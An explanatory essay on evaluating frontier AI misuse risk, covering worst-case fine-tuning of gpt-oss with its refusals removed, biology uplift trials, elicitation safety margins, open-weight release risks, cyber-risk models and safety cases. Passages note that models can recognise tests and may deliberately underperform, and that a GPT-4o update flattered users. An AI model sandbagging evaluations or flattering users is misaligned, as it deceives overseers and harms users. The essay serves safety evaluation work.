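OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after the harmful training. Part of the case was that the trained copy was no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. This reasoning is sound if OpenAI was right about o3. But in July 2025 the company began treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so its best models may already have been close to the threshold.

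OpenAI then asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. On most tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to make a significant difference. That conclusion depended partly on what two other companies released during the testing.

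SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also checked the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory troubleshooting, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools. It released the model in August 2025.

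### Whether "worst case" is a fair name

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model can do. Their training data was small and patchy, and their tools were simple. They did not, for example, have several copies of the model divide up a task. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, and some results had margins of error of several points. They also did not put the other open-weight models through the same harmful training, which makes the study more cautious because it overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to its rivals.

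They also did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, but they did check whether the filtering had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. With their refusals removed, the two models did about equally well in biology. An attacker may therefore gain little by putting the data back, but the result also means that the filter was a weak safeguard. Other developers have had better results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites research in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and suggests that the details of the filter matter.

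There is no fixed limit, like the capacity of a chemical tank, on what people will eventually get out of gpt-oss. The study makes pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's money and skill, since few criminals have anything like OpenAI's training software. But its assumptions about time are optimistic, because the weights will still be available when better methods are common. The test is more accurately described as OpenAI's best effort in mid-2025 than as a worst case. It was still much more informative than a test of the released version, which would have put the model's knowledge of biological threats at zero.

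### What people achieve with a model

A model's score also doesn't account for the person using it. Controlled trials do, by giving some people a model and others only the internet and comparing their performance. Researchers call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as a main term because it doesn't specify what a study measured or how. Two trials published in February 2026 show how much these details matter.

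In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

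| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47 people; the other 10 alternated between having a model and not |
| Main measure | Finishing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Without a model | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | About 5% |
| With a model | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) | Over 17% |
| Estimated effect | Success 0.79 times as likely | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |
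| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The models made a large difference on computer-based tasks. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The main exception was a virus design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The group with models did no better on it, perhaps because finding the right paper is much of what a model helps with.

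The main laboratory result is so imprecise that it is compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but hardly anyone finished. When they pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial provides good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

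The two results are compatible, because a person can find the right answer on a screen and still be unable to keep cells alive. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences, and a novice could not spot the errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing figures from such different studies and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

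Other trials have been smaller or harder to interpret. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory pilot with only five people in each group, whose results tended to favor the group with AI. It also lists a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stronger safeguards.

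### What the trials miss

Both trials studied people who were new to biology and not especially good at using AI. In the laboratory, 40% of participants who had models never uploaded a picture, although models can often identify what has gone wrong from one. On the computer problems, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. A determined attacker would have more time to learn. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

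In other ways, the laboratory trial was easier than a real attack would be. The novices did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the steps as separate tasks. A real attacker would have to do both and complete the steps as one continuous project, without being noticed.

Neither trial covers trained groups, who may be more dangerous than novices, or insiders, who can get past checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider. Researchers would struggle to recruit teams of experts for a trial, and to define success when the task is to invent something new.

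New models can also come out faster than laboratory trials can test them. In an essay for METR (2026), a senior author on the laboratory trial writes that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and OpenAI released Astra about a year after it ended, so the results may be a poor guide to current models. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. The author limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, because a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result only if it still controls the model.

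These trials are still worth the money, because test scores alone would have misled people. Models were already beating virologists on written questions in early 2025, and forecasters expected them to raise the laboratory success rate from 12% to 27%. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after the result.

### From a lower bound to a safety margin

OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, and the case for doing so is partly logical. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers missed a method that works. Attackers can try many methods and keep the best one, so new methods can only raise what they can achieve. Better software around a model can also make it more capable long after its release. Some models can now tell a test from real use, which is another reason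 to distrust a low score.

Developers allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin, a gap between the measured score and the score they consider dangerous. One way to set it is to require:

S + N + G × t < T

S is the measured score and T is the danger level. N allows for chance, since a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. G is the expected monthly gain from better elicitation, and t is the number of months until the developer next tests the model and can still act on the result.

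Suppose the danger level is 60% and a model scores 35% on a test with 52 questions, the number in one of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests. With so few questions, the margin for sampling error, N, is about 11 points at 95% confidence. Suppose also that better elicitation adds one point a month. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and will test it again in six months, the total is 35 + 11 + 6 = 52%, and the model passes. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't act on later tests, so the margin has to cover improvements in elicitation for as long as people might use the model. Over three years the total is 35 + 11 + 36 = 82%, and the model fails. It would have to score about 15% or lower to pass.

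G is the hardest number to find. A developer could estimate it by retesting an old model with today's tools and measuring how much its score has risen. It would need a separate estimate for each subject, because gpt-oss improved much more in biology than in cybersecurity. It should also add a margin to the average, since a single new technique can bring a year's progress at once.

A margin like this could have mattered for Astra, which fell seven points short of one of the thresholds for Critical ability in biology. On a test with 52 questions, chance alone could shift a score by more than that.

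### Models that anyone can download

Testing for the strongest misuse matters more when a model's weights are released openly, for reasons that Casper and colleagues set out. Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and with enough further training they can undo any safeguard inside it. People have already trained thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer can't see who is misusing the model or ban them.

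The developer also can't take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version because GPT-4o ran on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Typical misuse is a reasonable guide to much of the danger from a model on the company's servers, because each user has to get past the safeguards. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, note that with an open-weight model, one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An attacker with no special skill can then start from the conditions in the last row of the table of test conditions. The cost of running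 the largest models still limits who can use them, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model they control. OpenAI did the first with gpt-oss, but applied the same High threshold as for its other models. The second conclusion is also right, because the developer of an open-weight model lacks the monitoring and bans that make a capable model safer to offer. Harmful training in tests raises the lower bound on what the model can do, but a later attacker may still exceed it, so Tse and colleagues go too far when they describe such training as a way to find an upper bound.

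The opposing argument is that a release adds little danger if people can already download models that are just as capable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on this argument. The company compared its open-weight model Beam with 12 others and rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", although Beam came first, by a fraction of a point, on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Beam scored 61%, and 31% was enough to beat the typical expert. Wallace and colleagues accepted the same argument for gpt-oss but warned that risk can gradually increase over a series of such releases.

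Developers can delay publishing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order gives a developer time to observe how people misuse the model and to run a trial with human participants while it can still withdraw the model.

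## Estimating likelihood and writing the safety case: a worked example

Suppose a developer has identified three cyberattacks that its new model could make more common. The developer and all the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Events per year without the model | Events per year with the model | Loss per event | Added expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extortion by small groups | 20 | 26 | $10 million | $60 million |
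| B: regional power outage | 0.05 | 0.08 | $3 billion | $90 million |
| C: multi-country power outage | 0.002 | 0.0025 | $100 billion | $50 million |

For B, the added expected loss is (0.08 − 0.05) × $3 billion, or $90 million a year.

Under a worst-case rule, the developer covers C because it does the most damage. Under a credibility limit of 0.01 events a year, or once in a century, the developer leaves C out because it happens only once in 400 years even with the model. If the developer ranks the scenarios by added expected loss, B comes first, then A, then C. The choice of rule matters because banning accounts that write ransom notes would reduce A but do almost nothing about C.

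The baseline also affects the order. Ranked by total loss instead of the loss the model adds, A comes first at $260 million a year, followed by C at $250 million and B at $240 million. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know the added loss, but a government planning its cyber defenses might prefer the totals because it has to deal with outages whatever their cause.

### One uncertain frequency

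C's place in the ranking depends on its estimated frequency with the model, which nobody can check. If that frequency is 0.0029 a year (once in 345 years) instead of 0.0025 (once in 400), C adds as much expected loss as B. If it is 0.025 (once in 40 years), C adds $2.3 billion a year, about 15 times as much as A and B together. That frequency is also well above the credibility limit, so by underestimating it tenfold, the developer would have left out the scenario that matters most.

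Waiting for evidence would not help much. If C happens once in 400 years, the chance of a decade without one is about 98%. If it happens once in 40 years, the chance is still about 78%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

Some experts would choose the higher figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance above 10% even if society took pragmatic precautions. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, close to the higher figure for C. The survey's category is much broader than a power outage, so it doesn't give a frequency for C, but it shows that informed people might reject the developer's 0.0025.

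### Splitting a scenario until it disappears

Now suppose the developer divides B into ten variants, according to the region attacked and how the attacker gets in. Each has a frequency of 0.008 a year, so all ten fall below the limit of 0.01 and are left out of the safety case, even though regional outages still happen once in 12.5 years. With B and C both excluded, the safety case covers only A, which accounts for $60 million of the $200 million in added losses.

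This can happen without dishonesty. Analysts often narrow a scenario to estimate its likelihood more accurately, and each detail they add makes it less likely. To correct for this, the developer adds up the likelihoods of all the routes to the outcome before applying the limit, as is done for a chemical tank that can rupture from several causes. It can still test each route separately.

A group can also be too broad. "Any serious cyberattack" would exceed almost any limit, but it's too vague to test. A useful check is to add up the expected losses from everything the safety case leaves out. The developer could also make the limit stricter for larger losses, as Farmer did for reactors, so that C would have to be much rarer than B to be ignored.

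### Breaking a frequency into parts

When analysts can't count an event, they usually break it into parts that somebody can estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They calculated the yearly loss from each as:

Loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

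In their most detailed scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand payment. They assumed that, without AI, ten gangs of about ten people would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. That gives 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is believable.

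The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, running malicious code, gaining more privileges and moving through the network. Murray and colleagues used the same approach for attacks on power companies, which resemble scenario B.

Scenario C resembles none of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues favored attacks that had often happened before and removed those they considered unrealistic. This is sensible for a first model because common attacks leave more data, but it makes the model least useful for the kind of scenario whose frequency matters most in the example.

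### Asking experts

To estimate how AI changes these numbers, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons in a meeting and then answer again on their own. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts considered models that could pass tests of increasing difficulty. For each level, they estimated how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage would follow. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between.

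The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave appropriately wide ranges, but others gave narrow ones. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

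The experts answered only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists. When they compared the two methods on ransomware, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is also somewhat circular, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop of 22 experts.

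### Combining the answers

Analysts can combine uncertain estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values together and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the recorded results show how far the total could vary. Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds with the simulated specialists' answers for ransomware. The results for criminals using the best AI of late 2025 were:

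| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total loss per year | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |

The high estimate of the loss is about 200 times the low one. The most likely loss is almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, but AI could still raise the average loss. Murray and colleagues measured the effect of AI by comparing averages, which are well above the most likely value in a distribution with a long tail of large losses.

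With AI, the average loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists suggested that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by excluding the largest losses. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions.

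If C's frequency were as uncertain as this ransomware total, it could be about 14 times lower or higher than the estimate, anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.035 a year. The developer could reasonably ignore C at the low end of that range, but C would outweigh everything else at the high end.

The spread also depends on whether the factors vary together. Suppose a total is the product of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten from its low to its high estimate. If they vary independently, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 100, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. If they all rise and fall together, it is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. AI abilities tend to rise together, since a model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence. They explain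 that this is hard to fix because the number of possible relationships grows quickly, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Murray and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by linking every step to the AI model's test scores and drawing each round's values from a single expert.

### Updating an estimate with a test

Murray and colleagues arranged their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. Such a network lets an analyst calculate how a new test result should change the estimate of harm.

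A very small network for scenario B has only one uncertain fact, which is whether the model can get from a power company's office network into the computers that control the grid. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it can. If it can, there will be 0.15 outages a year, and if it can't, there will be 0.05, the same as without the model. The expected frequency is:

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.08

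The developer then runs a test that a capable model would pass 70% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable becomes:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6

The expected frequency rises to 0.11, and the added loss doubles to $180 million a year. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls to about 14% and the added loss to about $42 million. B would then rank below both A and C, although the same failure would probably lower the estimate for C too.

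*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI partly because they don't require a history of catastrophes. But somebody still has to supply the 0.15, and without a history that figure is a judgment. The networks also become unwieldy, since an item with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also can't represent a loop in which defenders respond to attackers, who then change their methods.

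### When a rough estimate is enough

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated that offering a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the public without special restrictions would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year worldwide. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, though that figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are their own judgments, and they did not collect a range of expert answers.

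Such an uncertain estimate can still be useful if it is far from the level that would change the decision. Anterola and colleagues compared theirs with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Even with the lowest starting figure, their estimate would be about $14 billion, so uncertainty about the starting figure does not affect whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

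They acknowledge another problem with the comparison. California's threshold applies to a single incident, but their total covers a year of attacks, and about 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing. In the invented example, this would mean adding up a very large number of cases like A and comparing the sum with a limit meant for B or C. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, which probably inflates the estimate most for these common crimes.

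### The case against the numbers

Some safety engineers think nobody should quantify the risk of rare disasters. Keith Miller, who spent years building risk models for oil and gas installations, sets out the objections in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018). Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals or loose fittings. Disasters have other causes, such as brittle metal or a mistake during maintenance. Analysts have few large leaks to count, so they draw a curve through the small ones and extend it to the large ones. Miller compares this to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. An AI developer would make the same mistake by using records of ransomware attacks to estimate the frequency of multi-country outages.

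Miller also rejects the common defense that errors cancel out when analysts only compare options. If one risk is 5 ± 1 and another is 4 ± 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3. This is a problem for Jackson and colleagues' suggestion that risk models can be useful if they identify the same measures as best, even when their estimates differ. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share errors. In the invented example, a 16% error in one frequency is enough to make C as important as B.

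In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer* (2022), Miller draws on their own career to describe an explosion at a plant whose risk models had directed attention to the areas with the most equipment. A water treatment unit outside the zones marked as risky exploded after flammable liquid got into the water through a fault elsewhere. Miller also reports that two major studies, one for the European Commission and one for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that such models could not be trusted to within four orders of magnitude. For C, a range that wide around the developer's estimate would run from once in 40,000 years to once in four years.

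Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder with words such as "unlikely". People who avoid numbers still make assumptions about likelihood. A developer that protects against B before C because it judges that B adds more expected loss is assuming that the model adds fewer than 0.0009 multi-country outages a year, even if it never states that figure. Stating it in the safety case lets a reviewer challenge it.

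In the 2018 paper, Miller criticizes unquantified scores, and the colored charts on which companies plot likelihood against severity, for being just as subjective. Miller prefers a reasoned argument about the hazards, their causes and the controls. But under British law, a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and judging that requires some idea of how likely the accident is.

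The reply does not answer the objection that a model can draw attention away from hazards it leaves out. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model covering only some scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores. The numbers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. They are a poor reason to exclude a scenario when the plausible range spans the limit, as it does for C.

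### Putting the scenarios into a safety case

The developer can cover C without determining how often it would occur. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) provide a structure for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber harm. They avoid a numerical risk limit because they think nobody can yet reliably show that a model meets one.

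The developer first claims that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For each scenario, it chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack and sets a pass mark by finding out how well attackers of different skill levels do on them. It then reports the results and the evidence that the tests brought out the model's full ability.

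Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest scenarios, those that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with an easy attack, it probably can't help with a harder one. The developer therefore selects scenarios by difficulty, whereas a worst-case rule selects them by harm and a credibility limit by frequency.

The model already helps with A, the easiest of the three, so the developer can't argue that it doesn't and has to show that its safeguards prevent enough of the harm. For B and C, the developer can still try to show that the model can't help. An attacker who wants to black out several countries (C) by breaking into power companies must do everything needed for a regional outage (B), several times over. If the model can't help with B, it can't help with C by that route, however often C might happen.

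| Part of the safety case | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering the model through the developer's own service, with monitoring, adds no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Scenarios | A, B and C, each defined by its outcome and including all known routes |
| Proxy tasks for B and C | Break into a simulated power company, reach the control computers and cause an outage; the model fails the safety test if it completes even one attack |
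| Results for B and C | No complete attack in 20 runs, with refusals removed, tools added and a stated computing budget |
| Results for A | Monitoring and bans reduce the extra attacks from six a year to an estimated two; a named executive accepts the remaining $20 million of expected loss |
| Exclusion | Theft of the model by a state |
| Reason for the exclusion | A separate security case covers it, and a named government agency has reviewed that case |

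The results for B and C are less conclusive than they look. A model that succeeds in 10% of its runs would still have a 12% chance of failing all 20. The computing budget also matters, because a model may succeed if it can work for longer. Anterola and colleagues describe tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

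Those tests also show how quickly this kind of argument has stopped working for the best models. No model completed all 32 steps before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts, but Mythos Preview, released in April, succeeded in six of ten. The developer of a model like that, or like OpenAI's Astra, has to rely on safeguards for B as well as A. The proxy tasks also become outdated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues suggested drawing tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them that May. By mid-2026, the best models solved about 93%, so the set could no longer distinguish between them.

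Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. For example, if the case for B depends on four independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, it should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### What would defeat the argument

Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The first seven rows of the checklist are adapted from their list, and the last three come from the invented example.

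| Possible defeater | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| A new kind of attack does its harm before monitoring detects it | Start with a small group of users and keep the ability to withdraw the model |
| The developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable model | Give the decision to a named person who isn't responsible for sales |
| Governments keep some attack methods secret | Ask a national cybersecurity agency to review the scenarios |
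| Evaluators chose tasks that the model does badly on | Have outside experts approve the tasks before testing |
| Separate scores miss what the model can do by combining skills | Test complete attacks as well as single steps |
| Attackers have better tools, prompts or training data | Set the pass mark low enough to leave a safety margin |
| The model deliberately underperforms | Train a copy on the task, and check whether its scores fit the trend for related models |
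| A scenario fell below the limit only because someone split it | Add up every route to the same outcome |
| C has a route that avoids the steps tested for B | Test that route separately |
| One fault disables several safeguards at once | Test the safeguards together, with the shared part switched off |

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately. Some models can now recognize when they are being tested, so developers have more reason to check for this.

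In the example, the untested route to C is the defeater most likely to invalidate the safety case. If power companies in several countries use the same control software, an attacker could tamper with an update at the supplier without breaking into any power company's office network. The 20 failed attacks would then provide no evidence about C, and the developer would have to test the model against a simulated supplier or admit that the safety case does not cover a multi-country outage.

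## Revising the scenarios after an excluded event

The developer in the invented example might think of the attack through a shared supplier in advance, or might first read about it in the news. Nuclear and chemical companies discovered several of the scenarios they had missed only when those accidents happened to them. Investigators then compared what the companies had assumed with what people knew at the time, and regulators had to decide whether to add the accident to the list of scenarios or change how companies drew up the list.

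### Three Mile Island

American reactors in the 1970s had to survive a design basis accident in which the largest coolant pipe broke. Engineers generally assumed that a plant that could cope with a large leak could also cope with a small one. The pumps could easily keep up with a small leak, but the engineers were also assuming that operators would leave them running.

On March 28, 1979, the water supply to the boilers failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the average dose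 to people nearby was smaller than that of a chest X-ray.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In early 1978, an engineer at the company warned in internal memos that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company did not send its customers new instructions before the accident.

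The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the large pipe break as a design basis accident and added requirements around it. Plant owners had to analyze small leaks, install instruments that showed the real position of the relief valves, and rewrite their emergency procedures. Operators previously had to identify the accident first, but under the new procedures they respond to symptoms, such as an overheating core, whatever the cause. This was probably the most valuable change, because a procedure based on symptoms can also work in an accident that nobody has listed.

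### Buncefield

Companies and regulators treated a large pool fire as the worst credible accident at British gasoline depots because gasoline vapor in the open usually burns without building up much pressure, unless walls or dense equipment confine it. Planners set the distance to nearby buildings based on that scenario.

Early on December 11, 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. Gasoline overflowed for more than 20 minutes and formed a cloud that spread beyond the fence. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened at six o'clock on a Sunday morning. Standard methods would have predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the neighboring car parks, below the threshold for harm in EPA's chemical rule, but the investigators estimated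 that pressures there were 700 to 1,000 millibars.

They needed several more years to explain the difference. The most likely cause was a line of trees and undergrowth at the edge of the site, which accelerated the flame. Nobody assessing the depot could have been expected to calculate that in advance. But overfilled gasoline tanks had already caused explosions at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, so an assessor who searched the accident record would have had reason to doubt that a pool fire was the worst case.

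The Health and Safety Executive afterwards began advising against almost all occupied buildings within 150 meters of a large gasoline depot. The investigators also wanted automatic protection against overfilling that did not depend on the tank's gauge. Depots elsewhere were slow to adopt these lessons. In October 2009, gasoline clouds exploded at depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India, within a week of each other. The Jaipur explosion killed 11 people.

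### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) first designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on the waves that reached the region after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In 2002, TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 meters, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that relied on past earthquakes. There was no record of a great earthquake in the part of the ocean trench nearest the plant, but a government research body concluded that same year that one could happen anywhere along the trench.

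In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated from this that a wave of up to 15.7 meters could hit the plant. Managers considered the forecast too uncertain to act on and asked the engineering society to study it. The society was still studying it on March 11, 2011, when a wave of about 14 meters reached reactor buildings that stood 10 meters above the sea. The earthquake had already cut the power lines, and the water disabled nearly all the backup generators. Three cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

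A second assumption failed at the same time. Under Japanese guidelines from 1990, designers did not need to consider a long loss of all mains and backup power, on the grounds that engineers would soon restore one or the other. That was reasonable only if the two were unlikely to fail together.

A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made, but the courts have been more lenient. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, and the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former managers to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges did not think the forecast had been reliable enough to require the company to act on it. That concern is reasonable, because managers receive many warnings that never come true, and it is easier to tell which one was right after the event.

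Comparing costs shows TEPCO's mistake more clearly than arguing about whether the forecast was credible. A sea wall would have been expensive, but suppose watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have cost $20 million. The accident has cost roughly $200 billion, so these measures would have been worth buying if they had a better than one in 10,000 chance of preventing it. A manager who doubted the forecast could still have ordered the doors while the experts debated.

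Japan's new regulator, set up in 2012, required owners of both new and existing nuclear plants to design for a tsunami larger than any on record for their site and to prepare for long power failures. In the United States, the NRC ordered owners to keep portable pumps and generators for use after any extreme natural event. Like the procedures written after Three Mile Island, this equipment doesn't depend on a correct guess about the cause of an accident.

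### Unimagined, or known and dismissed

The European Process Safety Centre, an association of chemical companies, set up a working group on "atypical scenarios", meaning accidents that a normal hazard study does not capture. Nobody knew that some of these accidents were possible. Others had already happened or been described by an expert, but the people who wrote the safety report had not heard of them or were not convinced. Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012) argued in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* that analysts could identify many such accidents with an ordinary bow-tie diagram if they made better use of past events.

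None of the three accidents was wholly unimagined. Babcock & Wilcox had a memo about the stuck valve, explosions like the one at Buncefield had happened before, and TEPCO had calculated the height of the wave. The physics of the Buncefield explosion comes closest to a surprise. This sample is small and biased, because investigators look for ignored warnings and usually find some, but it still suggests that companies should put as much effort into following up warnings as into imagining new disasters.

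If a company left out a scenario it knew about, it should make someone responsible for either including it or recording why not and when the decision will be reviewed. The company can defend against scenarios it did not imagine only with measures that work even when no one knows what has gone wrong, such as portable pumps at a reactor or the ability to switch off an AI model.

### The AI incidents of 2026

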